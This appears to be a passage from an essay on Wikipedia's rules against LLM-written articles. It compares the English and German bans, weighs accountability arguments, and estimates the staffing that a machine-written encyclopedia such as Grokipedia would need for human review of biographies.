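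Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, if the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, but Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation requires a person skilled in both languages to review the result.

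Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed the guideline and was the administrator who had blocked TomWikiAssist. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor because it can run all day and night. Another editor, Barkeep49, said it was important to Wikipedians that humans write their content. David Lovett, a veteran editor, thought the rule was not strict enough.

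German Wikipedia's editors had already adopted a broader ban. Their vote ended on 15 February 2026 with 208 in favour and 108 against, three votes short of the two-thirds majority that several opponents thought such a change should need. The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders can receive permanent blocks. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, editors may still use AI for fully checked translations, spelling and grammar corrections, and research whose results they evaluate. Critics objected that editors have no reliable way to detect AI-written text. The policy partly allows for this by instructing administrators not to block anyone in doubtful cases.

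The English guideline's stated reason is that AI-written text often breaks the core content policies, which may become less true as models improve. The guideline does not rely on the argument about accountability. Barkeep49's reason would still apply however much models improved, because it concerns who the writers are.

The ban nevertheless makes clear who is responsible. Wikipedia's information page on large language models places the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores AI-written material, and other editors can act without first finding a specific false sentence. This extends the rule for contentious claims about living people to all AI-written text, harmless or not.

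### The case for AI help with a responsible human

Wikipedia's failed proposal for a large language model policy would have allowed AI-written text if the editor checked it by hand and disclosed which model had written it. This would have answered the argument that machine writing must lose accountable judgement, because an editor who publishes a model's paragraph can still give reasons for it, lose an argument over it and be blocked. Editors treat an accurate paragraph copied from a friend's notes the same way, holding the person who publishes it responsible.

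With a model's help, a volunteer with poor English could also write about a politician whom English-language editors have neglected. A model could find details that an editor had missed, as Grok did about Adair, for the editor to verify. The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy for 2025 to 2028 favours using AI to help with research, find errors and fight vandalism, but leaves drafting articles mostly for later. The Decoder quotes the strategy as warning that new content would "overwhelm the capacity of the editors to moderate them".

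That warning explains much of the resistance. A model may take a minute to write an article that an honest editor needs three hours to check, so people will be tempted to check badly. Other volunteers, who never agreed to it, then have to do the checking. Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Requiring editors to disclose AI use wouldn't stop careless ones, who could fail to disclose it.

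For biographies of living people, this is a good reason for the ban as long as unpaid volunteers do the checking. But a company that pays its checkers can publish only as many biographies as they have time to check.

### What a machine-written encyclopedia would need

A machine-written encyclopedia could meet the four requirements for accountable judgement if its owner made these changes:

- A person approves each contentious statement about a living person before it appears. The site shows who approved it, by name or lasting pseudonym.
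- That person records a reason that the public can read, apart from private details.
- The subject can appeal to a second person who had no part in the decision and can change the text.
- The model cannot alter a passage that a person has ruled on until a person agrees. Otherwise a mass rewrite like Grokipedia's in March 2026 would cancel the rulings.
- Editors who repeatedly approve bad claims lose the job.
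- Somebody outside the company can investigate it and publish the findings.

The work would take less labour than the size of these sites suggests. If one in five of Grokipedia's six million articles is about a living person, it has 1.2 million such biographies. The table assumes a working year of 1,600 hours, and the other assumptions are guesses that a trial would have to test.

| Work for people | Assumption | Hours | Full-time staff for a year |
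|---|---|---|---|
| Check every biography against its sources | 4 hours each | 4,800,000 | 3,000 |
| Read every biography once | 27 minutes each | 540,000 | about 340 |
| Decide on contentious claims that a model has picked out | 1 biography in 10, 30 minutes each | 60,000 | about 38 |
| Check a random 1% of the other biographies against their sources | 10,800 biographies, 4 hours each | 43,200 | 27 |
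| Answer complaints | 1 subject in 100 each year, 1 hour each | 12,000 | about 8 |

The reading time is for an entry of 6,500 words, the average for politicians in version 0.2 of Grokipedia. At $50 an hour, checking everything would cost $240 million, more than the $185 million that Sanger gives as the Wikimedia Foundation's annual income. The last three rows together would take about 72 people and cost less than $6 million. New articles would add to these totals.

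The cheaper plan depends on the model to flag contentious claims. It would probably flag an accusation of fraud but might miss a biography that merged two accountants with the same name. Random checks would show how often it missed such errors, and if it missed them often, the company would have to check more biographies or publish fewer. The editors would then be responsible for a process as well as for individual decisions, much as a newspaper editor is when she relies on her staff.

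Paying editors would still leave no one to hold the company itself to account. Wikipedia's volunteers elect their arbitrators, and in 2025 volunteers caught a Foundation employee misusing a private tool. A company could set up an outside panel whose members it cannot dismiss. Meta created something similar, the Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts and is funded through a trust. Without such a panel, one xAI employee could give Reeve reasons and another could hear her appeal, but if the company told both to refuse, she would have no one else to appeal to.
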